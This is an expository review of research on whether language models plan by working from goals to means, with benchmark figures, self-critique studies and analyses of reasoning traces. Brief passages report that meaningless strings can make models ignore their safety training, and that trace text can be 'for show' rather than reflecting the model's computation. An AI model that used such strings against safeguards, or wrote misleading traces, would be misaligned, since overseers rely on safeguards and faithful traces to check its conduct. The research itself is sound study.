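The researchers kept only questions on which people largely agreed, which inflates the human scores. Even so, the stronger models' choices usually changed with the requirement, which is good evidence that they took it into account. Their most common mistake was to apply a requirement that was no longer there.

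The ten models did worst on questions where an object had to be in a particular place. When that requirement applied, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose "drive" 46% of the time on average.

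A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, without letting the models write out any reasoning. The car has to be there at any distance, so a planner that treated this as a precondition would always choose to drive. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car lowered it by a roughly constant amount. All seven models gave the requirement some weight, but in six of them a short distance outweighed it.

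Models can fail at a planning task even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't be met, such as planning a stop to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but it identified the problem and declined to plan around it only 54.8% of the time. The researchers had selected requests that caught out a strong model, so this is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Models that failed could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it on its own. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and went along with the request anyway in 44% of cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that to make an inference, a thinker must use the linking fact as well as have it, and here the models had it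 but didn't use it.

### When the prompt states the requirements

Travel planning mixes stated requirements, such as a budget, with unstated ones. *TravelPlanner* (2024) made it a standard test for language models, with 1,225 requests. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a later test with groups of travellers, the most common error by far was leaving out transport within a city. This resembles the car-wash mistake, because the plan requires the travellers to be somewhere but includes no way to get them there. Other failures have less to do with means and ends. *Trip+* (2026) reports that models were unreliable when a traveller's wishes or circumstances changed during the conversation, and that workable itineraries often suited the traveller poorly.

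Scores on such tasks also depend heavily on how answers are marked. On the practical problems in *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met 92.4% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63.2% of the problems. Infrequent misses can produce a gap this large, since a model that met each of six independent requirements 92.4% of the time would meet all six in 62% of problems.

The best recent results come from *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), which introduces 1,000 problems in Bangla about everyday life in Bangladesh, including recipes, journeys and work rosters. In one, a student has to print an admission card before an exam. The shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes and the journey takes 25, so the student can arrive at 8:35. That is early enough if the gate closes at 8:45, but the task is impossible if it closes at 8:30. Remembering how people usually prepare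 for exams doesn't help to tell these cases apart.

GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.7% of the problems correctly and recognised 99.6% of the impossible ones. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, scored 30.9% when it answered directly and 80.3% when it could reason in writing first. Always answering "impossible" would have scored 25.6%.

The old gap between everyday and formal planning has mostly disappeared in the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the classical planners on new formal problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely fails at everyday problems that state their constraints. The remaining gap is partly in the opposite direction. A PDDL file lists every precondition, but someone asking about a car wash doesn't mention that the car has to be there, and models that can follow hundreds of explicit rules still sometimes miss this. These tests differ too much in difficulty to show how large the reversal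 is.

### People depend on content too

Psychologists call it a content effect when people reason better about some subjects than others, even though the logic is the same. In the Wason selection task, a card puzzle, fewer than 10% of people choose correctly when given an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers. They do better with a rule such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves".

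Language models show the same pattern. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on both kinds of rule. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b got every problem about obligations and prohibitions right, but only 70% of those with arbitrary rules. Qwen3-32B scored 98.8% and 60%. Reasoning models are far better than most people at problems with arbitrary rules, but they still do worse on these than on problems about obligations and prohibitions.

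Beliefs can also interfere with reasoning. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when they found the conclusion believable. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar bias in several language models. They argue that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

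*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' success at planning to their knowledge of the world, because performance collapses when the names change. That was true of GPT-4 but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's own experiment also shows that familiarity isn't enough. The researchers showed models part or all of a plan from Blocksworld, which was familiar to all of them, and asked which of about 20 goals the plan served. Even with the whole plan, GPT-4o included the right goal among its top choices only 41% of the time, while the small reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did so 99% of the time.

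In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) better explain content effects as the result of recall and inference competing within one system. They asked people and language models to compare items in a ranking. When the ranking was familiar, such as countries by population, most models did better the further apart the two items were, as expected if they were comparing stored ranks. When the prompt gave a new ranking as a chain of statements, such as who is taller than whom, greater distance made the task harder because the answer took more steps. People showed the same reversal.

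The researchers then reversed familiar rankings, so that the prompt contradicted what the models had learned. Models often gave the familiar answer when they had to respond at once, but longer reasoning usually moved them towards the answer that followed from the prompt. In Qwen3-32B, erasing the stored ranking from the activations made direct answers about familiar items worse but left step-by-step reasoning intact. Disabling 32 attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier text, had roughly the opposite effect. The tasks involved comparisons rather than planning, but they show that a model can be swayed by familiar content and still have a working procedure for inference.

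A difference between familiar and unfamiliar problems therefore counts against grade 2, a fully general procedure, though people don't fully meet that standard either. It doesn't rule out grade 1, working out means from a represented goal. The car-wash errors are stronger evidence against grade 1, because a model that recommends walking has failed, at least on that occasion, to work from what the goal requires.

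More reasoning may not be enough to fix these failures. In Li and colleagues' test, telling four models to think step by step barely changed how well their choices tracked the hidden requirement, and asking them to list the necessary conditions first didn't reliably help. The prompts in the ranking experiments contained every fact the model needed, but in the car wash problem the model's inference depends on first recalling an unstated premise, that the car must be there.

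## Can a model tell whether its plan will work?

Someone who advises walking to the car wash to get a car washed would probably notice the mistake if they pictured arriving without the car. A planner that chooses a step because it helps reach a goal needs some idea of what the step will do, and should be able to use that idea to notice when the step won't help. If a model can't tell a working plan from a broken one, that is some evidence that it didn't choose the steps for their results.

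A skilled planner may still be poor at checking plans, just as writers miss errors in their own drafts. The reverse is also possible. The verifier VAL checks plans perfectly but can't produce one, and a language model could have learned to check plans reliably while still taking its own plans from memory. Good checking therefore shows that a model knows what actions require and what they change. Means-end inference depends on this knowledge, but good checking doesn't show that the model used it to choose its steps.

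### A plan with one bad step

Suppose a model writes the six-step plan for the three-block tower but replaces step 2, "put down C", with "stack C on B". The table tracks the state as a checker would.

| Step | Are the preconditions true? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear; hand is empty |
| 1. Unstack C from A | Yes | hand holds C; A and B are on the table; A and B are clear |
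| 2. Stack C on B | Yes | C is on B; A and B are on the table; A and C are clear; hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up B | No: B is not clear | |

VAL would report a failure at step 3, although step 2 caused it. A checker has to track what step 2 changed to catch this, because B was clear at the start. To repair the plan, the planner also has to work out that C belongs at the bottom of the tower and should therefore go on the table. The check uses the goal only at the end. If the plan were to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack A on B, every step would be legal, and the checker would find the fault only when it compared the result with the goal, which requires B to be on C.

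A checker may not need to work through the states in order. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to check plans by counting, even plans longer than any they trained on. This works in domains where every listed effect of an action changes something, as in Blocksworld. To find out whether B is clear, the network starts from 1 because B was clear at first, adds 1 for each action that clears it and subtracts 1 for each action that covers it. After step 2 the count is 0, so the hand can't pick up B.

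Counting fails if an action can "make true" a fact that is already true, since two such actions followed by one deletion leave a count of 1 for a fact that is now false. The proof concerns networks trained for this task under idealised conditions, so it doesn't show how any chatbot checks plans. But it does mean a model that knew what each action changes could check plans well without simulating them step by step.

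### GPT-4 as its own checker

Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, whereas finding one may take a long search. Many researchers therefore hoped that language models could improve their own plans by criticising them. Kambhampati's group was sceptical, because there is no reason to expect checking to be easier than finding for a model that does both by retrieval.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested whether GPT-4 could check its own plans on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate prompt had it judge the plan and explain any faults. Those comments went into the next planning prompt, and the process repeated until GPT-4 approved a plan or reached 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when the plan validator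 VAL checked them. In the self-checking runs, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that didn't work.

That 84% error rate overstates how often GPT-4 misses its mistakes, because the loop discards plans that GPT-4 rejects, leaving final plans that it nearly always approved. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) provides a fairer measure. Given 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones (15%). Even a checker this good will do badly in a loop. If GPT-4 can't solve a problem, and each of its 15 bad plans has an independent 19% chance of approval, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.81¹⁵, or about 96%.

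GPT-4 had some ability to recognise a working Blocksworld plan. It lost this ability when the actions had misleading names, rejecting 100 of 103 valid plans. Its accuracy on these problems was 79.6%, compared with 79.4% for rejecting every plan.

Stechly and colleagues also separated three jobs that earlier work had treated as one: deciding whether an answer is right (verification), explaining what is wrong with it (critique), and using the explanation to write a better answer. They added the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each task. In the last three columns, a sound checker judged the answers.

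| Task | One attempt | Own checks | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Same prompt, up to 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |

GPT-4 did worse at three of the four tasks when it checked its own answers, mostly because it rejected correct answers and then wrote worse ones. Its critiques were also unreliable. In the planning tasks, it often misjudged which preconditions were true.

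Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that GPT-4 gains mainly from having more guesses and a sound checker. Their conclusion fits three of the tasks but not ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87 problems when told which action failed and why, compared with 60 when told only that the plan was wrong. GPT-4 could apparently use a fact such as "B is not clear" to choose better steps, which is slight evidence of means-end inference.

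### Leaving the checks to a verifier

The last three columns are simple versions of LLM-Modulo, the method Kambhampati's group recommends, which pairs a language model with a sound verifier. If a plan fails, the model tries again, with or without an explanation of the fault, until the verifier accepts a plan or the attempts run out. Any plan the verifier accepts is certain to work, but the model may never produce one. For tasks that no single program can check, the group suggests several partial critics, each checking what it can, and accepting a plan when they all approve it.

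More guesses help less than one might expect. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every Blocksworld problem, it would solve more than 99% of them within 15 tries, but it solved only 68%. With misleading names, a 4% chance on every problem would lead to 46% solved within 15 tries, but it solved only 9%. GPT-4 must have had a fairly good chance on some problems and almost none on others. A verifier helps little with the harder ones because GPT-4 rarely writes a correct plan for it to select.

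Developers can also use the verifier during training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using VAL's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues trained small models on failed as well as successful attempts, to teach them to abandon a bad line and return to an earlier step. This raised the share of Blocksworld problems the models solved by 13 percentage points compared with training on correct plans alone. Learning to recognise failure can therefore make a model better at planning, even if the two abilities are distinct.

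### Self-critique after GPT-4

Later models have gained much more from checking their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and took the majority vote. With VAL as the checker instead, the score reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 68% to 89.5% with one check on each plan.

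The checking prompt mattered a great deal. The full version gave the rules of the domain and a three-part procedure for each action: find its preconditions, check whether they are true, and write out the resulting state. The researchers removed parts of the prompt and tested Gemini on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini's first attempts solved about 56% of them.

| What the checking prompt included | Solved after up to 10 rounds |
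|---|---|
| Rules and procedure | 79.5% |
| Procedure only | 74.4% |
| An instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| A general instruction to verify the plan | 57.5% |

So Gemini could track the effects of actions when told how, but it apparently didn't check its plans that way by default. If it had tracked the effects accurately while planning, the procedure would have found few errors in its first attempts. It may have tried to track the blocks while planning and made mistakes, because writing a plan directly gives a model less computation than writing out each state.

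On planning problems with misleading names, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the 37.3% it reached when the plan validator VAL checked its plans instead. Better checking could hardly have raised the score further, because for most of the remaining problems Gemini never wrote a valid plan.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found no such benefit when models had to act rather than write a whole plan. It tested GPT-4o and three other models in simulated tasks where an illegal action ended the attempt. Illegal actions ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 66% when a second copy of the model reviewed every action first. With the reviewer, more attempts also ran out of turns. The reviewer saw only what the acting model had seen, so it may have shared that model's mistaken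 beliefs. The models could check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. They recognised that a task was impossible in only 10 of 120 attempts at impossible tasks.

Neither study included a reasoning model, which may check a plan in its trace before giving it.

### Valid plans and wrong answers

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested the knowledge needed for checking and planning with 1,040 questions from 13 domains. With a few exceptions, the 15 models scored below 65% on each type of question. The table gives a three-block version of each type, with two of the models' scores on that type.

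| Question | Correct answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes if the hand unstacks C from A? | It holds C, and A becomes clear; C is no longer on A or clear, and the hand is no longer empty | 78 | 89 |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack C from A | 55 | 80 |
| Which fact can never become true? | C is on C | 32 | 66 |
| Which new fact must every plan make true along the way? | The hand holds B | 29 | 56 |
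| Which steps could a longer plan do without? | Picking up B and putting it straight back | 54 | 46 |
| Which actions are possible at the start? | Unstack C from A; pick up B | 25 | 44 |
| Which step of the faulty plan fails first? | Step 3 | 62 | 26 |
| Which action can never become possible? | Stack C on C | 1 | 12 |

Some of these scores are misleading. When o1-preview named the wrong failing step, it was usually off by one. Most models could write only 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 32,768 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B then found the first failing step 93% of the time. But it still listed all the possible actions only 39% of the time and scored 7% on actions that can never become possible.

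Models struggle with such questions even though Gemini 3.1 Pro can write valid plans with hundreds of steps. Neither study tested that model, so it might answer them better. A model could also plan well without knowing all the answers. A planner needs one useful action at a time, whereas the question about possible actions requires a complete list. A model that judged each of eight actions correctly 90% of the time would get the whole list right only 43% of the time. If this is the explanation, the low scores are evidence against an exhaustive forward search but not against backward chaining, which doesn't need the full list.

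Strict marking explains only some of o1-preview's failures. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists that contained no impossible actions, its score rose only from 44% to 57%. Many of its lists probably included impossible actions, any one of which would ruin a plan.

A remembered method could also produce long plans without much of this knowledge. The all-to-the-table recipe, for example, mainly requires knowing which blocks are on top. The question about unnecessary steps is the most relevant, because a planner that chose each step for a purpose should recognise a step that has none. The best score on it was only 65%, from DeepSeek V3. The question doesn't test purpose alone, though, since Llama 3.1 405B sometimes lost marks for writing a different, shorter valid plan instead of removing steps from the old one.

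Finally, a model's activations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of several Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. On questions about what an action changes, the probes reached 88%. If the models use this information when they plan, their answers understate how well they understand actions. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, so showing that the plans depend on it would require an intervention.

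## Do written reasoning steps produce the plan?

To intervene on activations, researchers need access to a model's inner workings and some idea of where to look. A reasoning trace is easier to work with because it is ordinary text. Anyone running an open model can delete or replace a line of the trace and see whether the answer changes.

On the simplest view, the model does its reasoning in the written steps, much as someone doing long division on paper does the division there. Suppose a model facing the three-block tower writes that B has to be on C before A goes on top, that A isn't clear because C is on it, and that it will therefore unstack C. In these lines, the model states the goal, lists what the goal requires and derives a step. If this view is right, nobody needs to look for backward chaining inside the model.

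Written reasoning steps produce the plan only if the steps are valid and the plan depends on them. A model that recalled the textbook answer on reading the prompt could write the same steps without using them. It would then give the same plan even if someone replaced the steps with nonsense.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Long traces in English are hard to check for validity. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, got round this by training small models to write traces that a program can check. The task was to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid with walls. The researchers solved 500,000 mazes with A\*, a standard search algorithm, which keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from. It always continues from the cell with the lowest value of

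*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The program printed a line whenever it added a cell to the list or finished with one. For example, "create 3 4 c5 c2" means that the cell at (3, 4) is five steps from the start and at least two from the goal. These lines formed the trace.

The researchers cut the vocabulary of a half-billion-parameter Qwen design to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained the models from random weights to write a trace and then a path. A checker replayed each trace and rejected it at the first mistake, such as exploring a wall.

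One model, trained on winding mazes without loops, found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace, which is close to what the simple view predicts. The link was weaker on harder mazes. In a smaller experiment, 87.9% of correct paths had valid traces when the search was as long as those in training, but only 51.8% did when it was somewhat longer. Trace validity is a strict standard, since a single error in thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, and an error about a dead end need not affect the path.

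The errors fit less well with the simple view that the written steps produce the plan. Across five kinds of maze, 42.6% of the first model's answers had a valid trace, meaning one that followed every rule of A\*, and a matching path. In another 8.2%, the trace was valid but the model gave a different path from the one the trace found. So in about one in six correctly executed searches, the search didn't determine the answer.

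Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding | Winding | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Winding | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Winding | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
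| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | no result | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Scattered walls | Caves | no result | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Their traces usually started from the wrong cell or ran into walls, yet writing them made the models much better at finding paths than models trained on paths alone. In these models, the written steps can't be the inference that led to the path. The computation that found the path happened in the activations, as it would in latent planning.

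Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than those trained on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help by being consistent, not by being correct. However, the drop is slight evidence that models do use correct traces, because replacing some of them shouldn't do much harm if models took nothing from them. A mixture may also simply be harder to learn from.

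Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, didn't reliably make the traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces and scattered walls, this training raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the equivalent model for winding mazes, that share rose slightly.

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained model with eight billion parameters, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others. I think they support the opposite conclusion. On long-corridor mazes, this model solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. In caves, swapped traces lowered its score from 61.5% to 38.1%. Swapped traces improved the score only relative to the model before any maze training, which solved almost nothing. The researchers suggest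 that the pre-training data may have included maze problems, so the model needed to learn only the answer format.

### Does a longer trace mean more work?

If a model works out its plan in the trace, harder problems should need longer traces. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the model trained on winding mazes on 100 grids without walls. It solved five, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

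On mazes like those in training, longer A\* searches did go with longer traces, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means the two orderings match exactly). On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is. An empty grid is easy for A\*, but it was unlike anything in this model's training data, and a long trace that ends in failure probably results from that unfamiliarity.

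Larger models show a similar pattern on renamed problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on four-block puzzles. The model's traces averaged 3,633 tokens with ordinary names and 16,186 with misleading ones, although a classical planner would do the same search either way. When the names were random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens. The extra length with misleading names may not be wasted, because the model has to learn what "attack" does in the puzzle, which a classical planner never has to do.

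### Traces as memory aids

Kambhampati now hypothesizes that a reasoning model still works by approximate retrieval, and that its written reasoning steps help it retrieve. He told Quanta Magazine that this is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind, though related words may help.

His group states the idea more formally in a position paper for ICML. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *PA*, a "prompt augmentation", such that

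P(model solves *T* given *T* + *PA*) > P(model solves *T* given *T*).

Training teaches the model to write *PA* for itself, but the formula doesn't require this text to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that meaningless strings can make models ignore their safety training, so unreadable text can change what a model does. They also cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces. When DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English, the model's accuracy fell.

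The paper argues that calling a model's written steps "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may lead research astray. In an experiment it describes, people who saw a trace of these steps were more likely to accept the answer, even when it was wrong. The paper recommends checking solutions instead of trusting traces, including where safety is at stake. It leaves open that some traces have a readable meaning, but argues that they needn't have one and that any such meaning may be a by-product of the human writing in the training data.

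However, the formula is compatible with the simple view, because "A isn't clear because C is on it" is also extra text that makes a correct plan more likely. The disagreement is about whether such text helps because of its meaning.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the "aha" DeepSeek's R1 sometimes writes in the middle of a trace can't mark a sudden realisation, because the model has no lasting internal state for it to change. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Reasoning Theater*, where they trained probes to read the answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Moments such as "aha" and backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured. On easy recall questions, though, the probes could read the final answer long before the trace revealed it, so much of that text was for show. The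 trace matched the activations more closely on hard questions that took several steps.

### Evidence that the steps matter

Turning on reasoning can greatly improve planning. On the everyday planning problems that Masud and colleagues wrote in Bangla, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's overall score by 49.4 percentage points without changing the weights. The model gave correct plans for 76.9% of the solvable problems, up from 19.5%, and wrongly called 2.0% of them impossible, down from 41.0%. Without reasoning, increasing model size from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the overall score by only 27.6 points.

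Recalling a finished plan wouldn't help much with problems that a single number can make impossible. But the gain doesn't show that the content of the traces mattered, since the small maze models also gained from irrelevant traces. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of image generation, argues that such gains can't be interpreted without a control in which the model gets other text of the same length. In work from New York University that Quanta Magazine describes, strings of dots could replace a readable trace.

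Changing individual steps is more informative. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stopped a trace just before a given sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They compared its answers when it wrote that sentence with its answers when it wrote something different. Sentences in which the model chose an approach or expressed doubt affected the answer most, and calculations affected it less.

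In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, making 20. That is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. This choice of means sharply raised its chance of finishing with the right answer.

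A necessary calculation can still score low on this measure, because the model nearly always does the same calculations once it has chosen a method. The main results also come from only 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

Other studies find that much of the written reasoning has little effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces short after each sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the trace for Gemma 4 26B, and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers then changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the changes came before the jump,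 and in 95% when they came after it. The text after the jump often included phrases such as "wait" and apparent rechecking, but it rarely changed the answer.

Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace, so these figures don't show how often a trace is unnecessary. The jump may also come after the important decision. In the binary example, the model hadn't yet done the conversion by the end of its thirteenth sentence, so making it answer there would have hidden that sentence's importance.

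Deleting a step and seeing no change is weak evidence that the step did nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often recover the answer from other steps, because traces are repetitive. A model may also write the deleted step again. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, prefer to let the model generate alternatives to a step. They found that hand edits had smaller and less stable effects.

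Recovery from a disrupted trace can show that a model is using the trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and passages from Wikipedia into the traces of nine models. The models then continued reasoning and usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt, and some of their traces more than tripled in length. A model that ignored its trace would not be expected to respond this way. Paraphrasing a trace without changing its meaning also lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt, so the style of the text mattered as well as its content.

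### From small mazes to large models

The maze experiments show that a trace can improve planning without describing how the model plans, so a higher score alone doesn't establish that the written steps are the model's reasoning. The experiments don't show that frontier models work this way. The small models had learned no language, so "create" and "close" meant nothing to them beyond their role in the traces, and they learned to copy a format that someone else had chosen. A large model has already learned how people use words such as "clear" and "because", and reinforcement learning then makes the traces that help it succeed more likely. The eight-billion-parameter model is closer to that situation, and swapped traces didn't help it.

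We still have no strong reason to expect frontier models' traces to be valid. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at Anthropic and New York University, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning encourages traces that reflect what the model is doing. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies hide the full text. Bohnet and colleagues print only a summary of the trace for one of their 50-block problems. In it, Gemini states the goal, works out how to uncover the block it has to move and checks the plan against the starting position. This looks like means-end inference, but nobody outside Google can change a line of the original trace and see whether the plan changes.

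The way a model's layers work gives some reason to think that a plan with a long chain of dependent steps requires the model to write down intermediate results. Filler dots give the model more passes, but each pass starts from the same dot. A result can then only move up through the layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. When the model writes a result down, the next pass can start from it. The written text could in principle be a private code, in which "C is on A" means something else.

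Kharlapenko and colleagues found some evidence of what a reasoning trace contributes to planning. As QwQ-32B worked on renamed Blocksworld, its activations for "attack" and other words used to mean "pick up" became more alike. Inserting these later activations early in a new trace made the model solve more puzzles, up to 43%, so they were helping it plan. The ordinary model QwQ was built from developed similar activations when it read the same traces. The text therefore contained information about what the actions do that even a model without reasoning training could extract.

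To show that a model plans from what is written in its trace, researchers have to change a statement and find that the plan changes to match. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) comes close to this test with a model that chooses routes from images. When the researchers gave it a plausible trace with the wrong directions, its decisions became almost as bad as when they substituted a fixed trace unrelated to the scene. But a model that merely copied "turn right" from its trace could produce the same result. In Blocksworld, researchers could edit a fact instead of an action. If they changed the trace to put C on B instead of A, a model reasoning from it would no longer unstack C to free A, and could begin by unstacking C to free B.

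## What search methods do small transformers learn?

The maze models that wrote irrelevant traces must have found their paths in their activations. To see how a network can do this, researchers have trained much smaller transformers to find routes through graphs, a task simple enough to analyze in detail. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them. The prompt lists the edges as pairs of numbers and specifies a start and a goal. The network has to output the nodes along a route between them.

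### Turning a plan into a route

Any classical planning problem can be drawn as a graph in which each state is a node and each action is an edge from one state to another. A plan is a route from the start to the goal. The graph for the three-block puzzle has 22 nodes, nine of them with a block in the hand, and 21 edges, each a move that can be reversed. Unlike the four-block graph, it is a tree, meaning it has no loops, so there is only one way to build the tower without undoing a move.

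*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding a route through a graph is equivalent to finding a proof in a very simple logic, where each edge is a statement such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur".

A path-finding prompt lists every edge, so the network can read that state 6 leads to state 7 without knowing what an action requires or changes. A PDDL file for Blocksworld gives four action rules, and the planner must work out the edges from them. With ten blocks, there are too many edges to list in a prompt. A Blocksworld goal such as "A on B and B on C" also has parts that can interfere with each other, as in the Sussman anomaly, whereas the goal in a graph is a single node. Path-finding therefore tests the search involved in planning but not the reasoning about preconditions and effects.

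### One step back in each layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on trees of 16 nodes. Each node led to at most two others, and the goal was always a leaf, a node that leads nowhere. The network had to write the route from the root to the goal without writing out any intermediate steps first. It got the whole route right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It had trained on 150,000 of the more than 10¹⁷ possible trees, so it can't have relied on memorized answers.

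Part of the three-block graph shows how the network does it when all the blocks are on the table and the goal is the usual tower.

```
1  all blocks on the table
├── 2  hand holds A
│   └── 4  A on B
│       └── 8  hand holds C, A on B
└── 3  hand holds B
    └── 5  B on C
        └── 6  hand holds A, B on C
            └── 7  A on B, B on C   (goal)
```

The prompt would give only the pairs 6 7, 5 6, 4 8, 3 5, 2 4, 1 3 and 1 2, followed by the goal, 7, and the start, 1. The network has to choose between nodes 2 and 3, which differ only in where they lead. Each layer has one attention head.

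| Layer | What the attention head does | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the first number of each pair to the position of the second; copies the goal to the end of the prompt | 7 |
| 2 | Finds the pair that ends in 7 | 6 |
| 3 | Finds the pair that ends in 6 | 5 |
| 4 | Finds the pair that ends in 5 | 3 |
| 5 | Finds the pair that ends in 3 | 1 |

The search has reached the start, and the head in layer 6 stops climbing. The network outputs 3, which means picking up B, and then runs again to find the next node. This is backward chaining, except that the network looks up a pair, whereas a planner would have to work out which action achieves a missing fact.

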